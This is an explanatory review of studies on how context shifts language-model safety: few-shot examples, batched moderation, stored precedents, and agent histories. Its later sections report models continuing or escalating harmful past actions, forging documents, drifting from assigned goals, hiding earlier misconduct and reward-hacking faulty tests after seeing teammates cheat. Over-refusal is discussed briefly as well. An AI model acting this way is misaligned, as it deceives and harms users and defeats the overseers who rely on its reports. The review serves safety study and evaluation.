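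The willing phrase also affected compliance, again in a direction that depended on the model. Compared with demonstrations without a fixed phrase, it raised harmful compliance by 9–16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19–23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel guess that the phrase either makes Gemma more cautious or disrupts the way it normally begins a helpful answer. In either case, a test that only checks whether a model picks up a repeated format would be misleading about its safety. Llama would look highly suggestible and Gemma hardly at all, although Gemma's compliance rose far more.

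### Harmless examples beside a safety instruction

Developers often put a few sample answers in a system prompt. Two studies tested whether these interfere with safety instructions. Both used harmful requests that already contained a known jailbreak technique, so they measure how well a defence resists attack.

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, found that a system prompt describing the model as an AI assistant reduced harmful replies in every model they tested. When they also added three random examples from a general instruction-following dataset, the share of harmful replies rose in all ten open models, by 0.3 to 17.5 percentage points. It fell by about one point in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and stayed near zero in Claude 3 Haiku.

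In some of the open models, the harmless examples cancelled much of the system prompt's benefit. However, all ten still gave fewer harmful replies with the system prompt and examples together than with neither. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the rate of harmful replies was 47.1% with neither, 26.4% with the system prompt alone and 43.0% with both. Mou and colleagues did not test the examples on their own in this setting, so the result does not show that the examples weakened the models' underlying refusals.

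Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared two safety prompts. One described the model's role as a safe assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe answers. Both told it to refuse harmful requests. Adding three harmless question-and-answer pairs, such as one about the capital of France, changed the share of safe replies as follows:

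| Model | Change with the role prompt (points) | Change with the task prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.4 | −9.7 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.6 | −21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −5.0 | −4.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that harmless examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about role prompts is doubtful. They report an average gain of 2.0 points in models without reasoning, but the four figures above average 1.4, and including the reasoning model lowers that to 0.1. Across all four of their test sets, the average change was −0.6 points. The decline with task prompts is better supported, although it came mostly from two older models, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning improved. They also used only one wording of each prompt, so the difference could be due to the wording rather than the type of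 prompt.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long runs of harmless examples could match or beat harmful ones at getting Llama models to comply with harmful requests. However, the prompts also told the models to drop their rules, so the examples may not have this effect by themselves.

### One harmless question, or a related one

A single harmless turn can strongly affect how newer commercial models respond. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each of the 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. Jordan sent each request ten times on its own and ten times after the model had answered a neutral factual question about the same type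 of institution. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it was.

Compliance fell in all nine models after the factual question, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 went from 29.3% to 10.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.8% to 41.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 0.7%.

This is the opposite of what a general habit of answering would produce, but it isn't clearly an improvement in safety. The requests were borderline, and Jordan notes that, under published rules, deployed models should not refuse to give opinions of this kind because of their topic. Some of the drop may therefore be over-refusal. A factual question may also set a factual tone that makes the model less willing to offer an opinion. Testing a harmless question on an unrelated subject would have helped to separate these explanations, but Jordan did not do this or test a longer run of harmless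 questions.

An earlier turn can also raise compliance. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion techniques raised compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. According to Jordan, the strongest technique was commitment, in which a scripted earlier turn shows the model granting a smaller request before the user asks for more. It raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's own experiment, the neutral factual question lowered GPT-5 mini's compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%.

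The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable. But the changes went in opposite directions, which suggests that how the earlier turn relates to the final request matters more than whether the assistant has already been helpful. A smaller version of the same request moves the model partway toward the harmful answer, while a neutral question does not.

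Harmless background information can also make a harmful request look innocent. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store memories of a user's hobbies, work and daily life and retrieve some of them before replying. In one example, memories of hiking led an assistant to treat a malicious request as a question about campfires. Across five memory systems, GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies rose from 14.5% without memories to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

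To find out which memories mattered, Guo and colleagues gave users extra harmless conversations about one theme, such as illness or money troubles, and tested GPT-4o with one of the memory systems. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the harmful request. For requests on other subjects, they stayed about the same or fell. The assistant retrieved three memories each time, so the difference came from the subject of the memories, not their number.

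## When a model judges many items in a row, do earlier verdicts change later ones?

Companies use language models to moderate comments, review code and grade answers, often with many items in one context. A model that has just approved forty comments might seem likely to approve the next one too readily.

Earlier verdicts change later ones, and so do the texts of neighbouring items. These effects can make later verdicts more lenient or stricter, and the evidence so far does not show that a run of approvals makes a model steadily more lenient.

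### Why many items share one context

Every request to a model must include the instructions, such as a moderation policy, so a company that judges items one at a time pays for the same text thousands of times. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of labelling 100,000 texts on four questions. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt, instead of one text and one question, reduces the job from 400,000 calls to 4,000 and cuts token costs by over 80%.

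In one study, eight commercial models classified 3,962 tweets that already had expert labels. Six of them stayed within two percentage points of their one-at-a-time accuracy when they judged tweets in batches of up to 100. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide suggests putting several messages in one prompt when moderation need not happen in real time, but warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

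Items can share a context in two ways. In a conversation, each item arrives in a new turn, and the model judges it before seeing the next. In a batch, one prompt lists all the items and the model writes all its verdicts in one reply, so it has read every item before it judges the first. Engineers also use "batch" to mean separate requests that a server processes together. Those requests share no context. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* found that processing them together changed only 0.51% of safety labels in one test.

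### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the conversation layout on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,088 calls. The models judged, yes or no, whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone and after a prepared history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced between the two.

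On average, the history of earlier verdicts moved the probability of a later verdict by about five percentage points. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Items on which a model was unsure moved most, by 13.5 points, compared with 4.1 points for items it had always answered the same way when they stood alone. Histories of mostly "no" verdicts moved answers about 1.5 times as much as histories of mostly "yes" verdicts.

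Fifty earlier judgements had no more effect than five, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking the harmful answer kept becoming more likely as examples were added. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so the shift may appear after a single verdict. It also may not level off in every model, since a follow-up that measured the probabilities directly found that the shift in Llama 3.2 3B grew between 5 and 50 turns.

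The direction of the shift is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Temkit writes that histories pulled answers mainly toward "no". But by the paper's formula, the share of "no" answers fell by 11.3 points after a mostly-"no" history and by 10.1 points after a balanced one. The share of "yes" answers rose by 5.3 points after a mostly-"yes" history. On that reading, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and in the moderation task "yes" means that a comment is acceptable. In one set of examples that fits this reading, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time it saw them alone and approved them every time after ten mostly-"no" verdicts.

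The contradiction also affects the headline five-point average, which combines falls in "no" with a rise in "yes", so the changes partly cancel out. Counting all three as movement toward "yes" gives an average of about nine points. The experiment is good evidence that earlier judgements shift later ones, but it cannot show whether the shift is toward leniency.

The study has other weak points. One author wrote the test items and built the histories. Five hired annotators agreed only moderately on which items were clear and which were borderline, scoring 0.53 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and only 0.28 for code review. About 7% of the replies contained no readable "yes" or "no", and counting all of those against the effect would shrink it from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025. The result is least certain for content moderation, the task that matters most for safety, where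 the confidence interval that allows for the small number of items runs from −0.23 to +0.01.

Temkit also tested whether any long conversation has this effect, using two small models on the code-review items. Fifty balanced judgements lowered the share of "no" answers by 30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty factual questions and answers lowered it by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier turns being judgements.

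This result also weakens the paper's conclusion that five skewed turns are enough to shift verdicts, wherever they appear. Temkit placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a fifty-turn history and found a shift of 36 to 39 points each time. But the other 45 turns were balanced judgements, and a fully balanced history had already moved the same two models by an average of about 38 points, so the five skewed turns may have added nothing.

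### What a different batch changes

Xie and Alanwar studied the batch layout in *Judged in Company*. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated harm in social-media comments, graded short science answers and predicted the star ratings of reviews, with 2,000 items per task. Each model judged every item alone and then in three random arrangements of batches of 25.

Qwen3-4B graded a student's correct answer about an organism's range of tolerance as correct when judging it alone, partially correct in two batches and correct in a third, with high confidence each time. A new random batch changed 11–22% of harm and grading decisions in these models, and 6–15% in four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters). Star ratings were easier to judge, and only 2.9–3.9% of those decisions changed.

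Batching barely changed accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy by how well the verdicts separated items that people had labelled differently, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For harm and grading, the score changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change, because new errors replace old ones. Suppose a model makes 25 errors on 100 comments in each of two arrangements, and 18 of these errors are on the same comments. It is 75% accurate both times, but 14 comments get a different verdict. A researcher who wants to know what share of tweets take a certain view can take reassurance from Pipal and colleagues' accuracy figures, but those figures are weak evidence about whether each person's comment gets a consistent verdict.

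### Why small influences flip many verdicts

A flip is a verdict that changes between two contexts, for example from harmful to acceptable. Xie and Alanwar explain the flip rate with a model in which each item has an underlying score and the verdict depends on whether that score passes a threshold. The context nudges the score up or down, which can flip the verdict on an item close to the threshold but not on one far from it.

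Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that the threshold is at the median, and that context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores. The shifts caused by context then have a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1. If the same item appears in two unrelated contexts, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141 and an average size of about 0.113. The density of the bell curve near the median is about 0.399, so about 0.113 × 0.399, or 4.5%, of items get scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

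The exact formula at the median is

flip rate = arccos(1 − *D*) / π

where *D* is the context's share of the variance. A share of 10% flips 14.4% of decisions. In the harm and grading tasks, the estimated share was between 6% and 24%, which matches the flip rates of 11–22%.

Most moderators flag far fewer than half of all items, so fewer items lie near the threshold. If a model flags 10%, the same 1% share of variance flips about 2% of all decisions, which is still a lot compared with the 10% it flags.

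The flip rate grows with the square root of the context's share of the variance, so cutting that share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, would lower the flip rate at the median only tenfold, from 4.5% to about 0.45%.

### Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts

A batch could affect a verdict through the other items' texts or through the verdicts the model has already written. To separate the two, Xie and Alanwar stopped each model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited the text so far, and read off the new verdict. The figures cover harm and grading:

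| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Use the earlier verdicts from another batch, keep the texts | 7–23% |
| Use the texts from another batch, keep the verdicts | 9–26% |
| Use both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Lower each earlier verdict by one level | 8–54% |
| Use the verdicts the model gave the same neighbours when alone | 2–12% |

Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts affect a model's decisions to a similar degree. Their effects overlap, since replacing both at once changed fewer decisions than the total from replacing each separately. Some of the change may come from the mismatch itself, because a model would not normally see one batch's texts beside another batch's verdicts.

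There is also evidence from ordinary, unedited batches that earlier verdicts may affect later ones. When the researchers reordered the other items, 4.0% of decisions changed for the item in first place, which the model judges before writing any verdicts. At four later positions, 9.9–11.8% changed. All these figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether lenient verdicts lead to more lenient verdicts.

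### Past decisions as a guide

Some systems look up similar past cases and show the model how an earlier reviewer or model decided them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using requests such as refunds under a written policy. They chose close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four tries and denied in others. Each request came with three past cases that were copies of it with a few details changed. The researchers varied the recorded decisions and the facts separately.

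Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 30 to 55 points in DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The facts of the cases pushed the other way. DeepSeek's approval rates on nine policies paraphrased from real ones were:

| Recorded decisions | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
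| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. The facts of past cases may affect verdicts because the model compares the new request with them. A refund request from a customer who played a game for three hours looks weaker next to requests from three customers who stayed under the two-hour limit.

When the records were correct, the model approved 44.1% of cases when shown past approvals and 28.7% when shown past denials, both below its rate with no past cases. Approval rose well above that rate only when the records wrongly listed cases that deserved denial as approved. The danger in this design therefore comes more from mistaken approvals in the store than from approvals in general.

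Recorded decisions also had a larger effect when their cases closely resembled the one being judged. When DeepSeek saw cases based on a different request under the same policy, switching the decisions changed approval by 9 points instead of 43.

One test by Yao and colleagues more closely resembles a moderator working through a queue. DeepSeek first decided three clear cases in the same conversation, either all approvals or all denials, and then a borderline request. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after the approvals, but the confidence interval ran from −26.8 to +5.4, so there was no reliable effect. With only 32 requests and three earlier decisions, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

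### Which way the errors run

Batching can make a model more lenient overall. In the harm task, a small Gemma-4 model flagged 49% of comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, and IBM's Granite went from 59% to 43%. The rate also fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in three of the four larger models, but GLM-4 stayed at 48% and Qwen3-4B rose from 58% to 60%. *Judged in Company* also cites a 2024 study by Matter and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches.

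These results compare judging comments alone with judging them in batches, so they do not show that a model becomes more lenient with each approval. Gemma-4 and Granite were also slightly better at separating harmful from harmless comments in batches, even though their strictness changed. Whether the looser standard is a mistake depends on the platform's policy.

In another task, the direction varied with the mix of items. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which papers were relevant to five literature reviews, one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of the decisions of Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% of those of GPT-5-mini. The net change in the share of papers that each model included was:

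| Papers that were truly relevant | Llama-3.3-70B (points) | GPT-5-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more papers when relevant ones were rare and far fewer when they made up half the set. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model comparing 20 papers side by side may tend to include a middling share of them, but they had data from only one balanced review. Telling the models the true share of relevant papers did not fix the problem. If the pattern carried over to moderation, a platform with few harmful posts might see more false alarms rather than more misses, but the study involved no harmful content.

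### A harmful item among harmless ones

The errors are more one-sided when a model answers the items instead of judging them. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed one harmful question in a prompt with several harmless ones. Six models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered at most 2% of 100 harmful questions when asked each one alone, but gave harmful answers to 52% to 82% of them in batches.

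The evidence that harmless exchanges rarely weaken refusals comes from exchanges that were already complete when the harmful request arrived. In a batch, however, one reply has to cover all the questions, so a blanket refusal would leave the harmless ones unanswered. Kim and colleagues scored possible replies with four reward models of the kind developers use in training. As the number of harmless questions grew, answering everything came to score higher than refusing everything.

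Moderation tools also missed more harmful questions when they were batched. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, flagged 92% of harmful questions presented alone but only 27% in batches of nine. OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 69% to 43%, and Microsoft's from 37% to 19%. Each tool gave one verdict on the entire prompt, so no earlier verdicts were involved, and the drops concern how well the tools detect a harmful item within a larger text. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, found that one malicious item can also disturb the answers to other items in its batch.

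### Keeping items apart

Temkit recommends giving each item its own context, at least when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences or the item is ambiguous, and so do Xie and Alanwar. Other items then cannot influence the verdict.

It also costs less than it used to, because providers can store the shared instructions and charge less for rereading them. Let *S* be the number of tokens in the instructions, *L* the number in each item, *k* the number of items per batch and *c* the price of a stored token as a fraction of the normal price. Ignoring output and the cost of storing the instructions the first time, the input cost per item is *cS* + *L* for items judged alone and *S*/*k* + *L* for a batch without storage. With instructions of 2,000 tokens, comments of 100 tokens, batches of 25 and stored tokens at a tenth of the price:

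| Method | Cost per comment, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Alone, without stored instructions | 2,100 |
| Alone, with stored instructions | 300 |
| In a batch of 25, without stored instructions | 180 |

In this invented case, storing the instructions recovers most of the saving from batching. This works only if the instructions come before the item, and commercial providers store only texts above a minimum length, which is between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide describes another option for developers who can wait for results. The service halves the price of large jobs and, despite its name, handles each request independently.

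Voting is a weaker remedy. Xie and Alanwar had the models judge every batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict. This used nine times the compute and left 52–60% of the verdict flips between two arrangements. Majority verdicts from fifteen different random batches still differed from the verdicts on items judged alone in 8.4–17.8% of decisions.

When judging each item in a separate context is impractical, Temkit advises shuffling the items, mixing likely approvals with likely rejections, and watching the running ratio of the two. In a test where three models judged a series of items, the mixed order removed the drift along the series but left a larger average shift than a sorted order did. The drift in the sorted order may have appeared simply because the clearly bad items all came last. A running ratio can reveal a general change in strictness, but it will miss changed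 verdicts that cancel out. To catch those, a company can have the model judge a sample of items both alone and in batches and count how many verdicts differ, which requires no human labels.

Yao and colleagues studied systems that look up past cases, and tested having a model decide each stored case again from its facts before showing it. When they corrupted 25% of the recorded decisions, choosing the cases most likely to come up, DeepSeek's decisions shifted 40.2 points toward the false records. Rechecking reduced the shift to between 4.9 and 9.8 points, but this result comes from an analysis they added later. In their planned test, which used random errors, rechecking missed its target of a 70% reduction, partly because the checking model made mistakes.

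Judging each item in a separate context stops one verdict from affecting another, but the verdicts can still be wrong. In the harm and grading tasks, rewording the instruction changed 3–8% of the verdicts on items that the models judged alone. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed from the verdict on the item alone, the majority verdict matched the human label more often.

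## Will a model continue harmful conduct shown in its own history?

An agent needs its earlier steps in context to carry out a task, whereas a moderation system can judge each comment in a separate context. To fix a bug, for example, the agent needs a record of which files it has read, what it has changed and which tests failed. Any harmful actions in that history therefore stay in the context too.

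Most recent models usually stop harmful conduct shown in their own history when nothing else in the context endorses it. Many of them continue if the context does endorse it, for example through an instruction to stay consistent with past behaviour or a label showing that an earlier violation passed a check.

### An agent's log as a set of examples

In each round of an agent's work, the model chooses an action, usually a tool call, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the context. After fifty rounds, the context holds fifty situations, each followed by a response, in the same layout as the questions and answers in a many-shot prompt.

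Unlike separate demonstrations, the steps in a log belong to one task, so continuing as before is usually right. An agent that has renamed a function in nine files out of ten should rename it in the tenth. Earlier steps are also evidence of what is allowed. If an agent skipped an approval step and the task went on normally, a model reading the log could conclude that approval is optional.

The actions in a model's history may not be its own. One model can take over from another halfway through a job, several agents can share a log, and an attacker can insert false entries. In experiments, researchers also write a harmful history, present it as the model's past and record what the model does next.

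### Three harmful actions and an instruction to stay consistent

For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and AI governance. Each scenario lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next actions. Two are safe (reporting the problem and stopping, or pausing for a reviewer), and the other two continue the harmful course or escalate it. In one scenario, a student has sought out, bought and studied a leaked exam paper, and the options range from telling the instructor to sharing answers with other students.

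Seventeen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba faced every scenario under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only asked the model to choose an action. The other added one sentence requiring it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. These are the shares of scenarios in which ten of the models chose a harmful action:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to stay consistent |
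|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The models often escalated the harmful conduct. In one scenario, a graduate student has discarded inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. Under the neutral prompt, 16 of the 17 models handed it over. With the added sentence, 13 chose a harmful action, and nine of those chose the worst option, forging a backdated document to justify the exclusions.

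Six models chose harm in at least a third of the scenarios even under the neutral prompt. The order of the options caused some of this. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them, the rate of harmful choices under the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 48% to 42% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under the consistency instruction, rearranging them changed the rates by at most seven percentage points in the five models tested.

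Another test kept the consistency instruction and varied how many of the three past actions were harmful. With no harmful actions, 16 of the 17 models chose harm in at most 7% of scenarios, and GPT-4o mini did so in 8%. A single harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 4% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models reached at least 72% after one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and rose to 76% after two, although the threshold given for it in the paper's abstract is three.

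Claude Opus 4.7 levelled off near 70% in this test, even with three harmful actions in its history. Rodríguez Salgado reads this as a more gradual response to the history. But Opus scored 91% in the main test under the same condition, with three harmful actions plus the instruction. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the gap may instead be due to variation between runs.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

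The study has no condition without a history, and none that pairs a safe history with the neutral prompt. For the four leading models, the top four in the table, the results look like this:

| | Three safe past actions | Three harmful past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | Not tested | 0% |
| Told to stay consistent | 7% or less | 91–98% |

The untested condition matters little for these four models. The harmful history led to no harmful choices without the instruction, and the instruction led to few without the harmful history, so the effect needs both. The untested conditions matter more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often chose harmful options under the neutral prompt. The history may have caused this, or the model may favour those options anyway. A test without a history would help to tell which.

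The main result may reflect obedience to a bad instruction more than the influence of past behaviour. If every past action was harmful, an order to stay consistent with them is in effect an order to choose a harmful option. The order also appears in the system prompt, which models learn to treat as authoritative. Obedience could also explain why smaller models did better, since they may follow instructions less closely. Rodríguez Salgado suggests instead that larger models are better at following demonstrations. Testing a plain order to choose the harmful option, with no history, would help to separate these explanations.

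The setting was artificial. The past actions were one-line summaries rather than real tool calls and results, and the models named a choice without carrying it out. Rodríguez Salgado also switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before acting. One person wrote all the scenarios and decided how harmful each option was.

### Longer histories without the instruction

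Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used histories closer to real agent logs. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut off each transcript late in the misconduct, presented it as the model's own past, and let the model write one more response, with no instruction to be consistent.

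GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models, release date predicted the result better than size did.

A model that stops the harmful conduct may still not acknowledge it. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in about 38%, and most models in fewer than 10%. An agent that returns to its task without mentioning the misconduct leaves the user unaware that, for example, someone's private data has already been sent elsewhere.

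Some of the good scores may come from models noticing that the history was fake. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it said no in 88% of the transcripts. They had no genuine transcripts of such misconduct, so they could not tell how often it would disown its real actions. Another of their experiments suggests that a model can reject a harmful history without recognising it as fake. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, they inserted reasoning that argued against Opus 4.5's usual answer. The model abandoned that reasoning 86.8% of the time, but its accuracy at detecting the insertion was 52.7%, close to chance.

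A history can also lead a model away from its instructions even when no single step is shocking. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions. They measured drift roughly as the share of the money in stocks that worked against the assigned goal. When models worked alone for 30 steps, drift stayed at or near zero for all of them except the older GPT-4o mini.

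Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly increased it. Versions with reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a related test that switched goals partway through, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Some of the measured drift therefore comes from failing to sell earlier holdings rather than deciding to continue the earlier behaviour.

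In another test, the models generated the history themselves. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

These experiments test disobedience more than harm, because drifting toward lower emissions is hardly harmful. In a second simulation, models managing a hospital queue were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first, and drift meant treating the sickest first. Most models given a history of drift in this simulation returned to the assigned goal, which suggests that the effect depends on the task. It may also depend on the length of the first phase, because drift in the stock simulation was generally worse after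 32 steps than after 16.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

A harmful history can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first saw it after fine-tuning, when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to give harmful answers to questions on other topics.

Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples in the prompt can have the same effect, with no change to the weights. Prompts in this line of work list questions with harmful answers on one subject, then end with an unrelated question. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and they found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

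A prompt that shows harmful replies in the model's own history exposes the model to harmful text and invites it to continue as the author of that text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented eight answers giving reckless financial advice either as earlier replies in a question-and-answer pattern or as excerpts from documents, with identical wording. Each version preceded 64 test questions, and the comparison ran with ten different sets of eight answers. A second series used reckless advice about extreme sports.

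A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

| Harmful answers about | Shown as earlier replies | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

One test question was from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the document version, Gemini suggested learning a few phrases and meeting people. After the earlier replies, it advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For finance, the rate on these questions was 28.6% after the earlier replies and 1.1% after the document version. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading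 found similar rates.

The question-and-answer layout was not the cause. When Liu and colleagues kept it but labelled the answers as bad examples or as cases about other people, the rate was 0% or 0.8%. When they kept the document layout but asked the model to continue in the same style, it rose to 68%. They also ran all four combinations of content and instruction, including the one missing from *History Anchors*:

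| Finance documents | Neutral | Told to continue the style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 0% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice of the same length | 0% | 0% |

As in *History Anchors*, the model acted harmfully only when it had both harmful content and a reason to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same results, because a model that follows any advice does harm only when the advice is harmful. That explanation fits their first comparison less well, because neither version told the model to imitate anything.

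The source of the text also mattered for some models. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful finance answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in results returned by a tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers at similar rates, 52.4% after its own turns and 44.8% after tool results. Grok 4.1 gave them 35.2% of the time after its own turns but only 1.0% after tool results. An agent framework that merges tool output into the assistant's text would remove the distinction that protected Grok.

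The effect did not appear in every model. When the history contained earlier replies but no instruction to continue, 10.9% of Grok's replies on finance and 6.2% of Kimi K2.5's on false beliefs were misaligned. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each gave only 32 answers per condition, to 16 questions. A model with a true rate of 5% would still give none in 32 answers about one time in five. Larger runs on open Qwen and Mistral models also found no consistent gap. GPT-5.5's result matches its 0% under the neutral prompt in *History Anchors*, but does not show how the model would respond here to an explicit instruction to continue.

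Gemini's rate on finance fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This is the opposite of the trend in many-shot jailbreaking, but Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the choice of examples could explain the result.

The distinction also held when a search system chose the documents. With the same retrieved documents, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions when told to use them as evidence and 18.8% when told to follow the behaviour in them. For sports questions, the figures were 2.6% and 54.5%.

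### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's histories as well as their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The study had 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agent sessions, about 80% of which used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

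Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed that test or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

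Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was marked as accepted or rejected depending on whether it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

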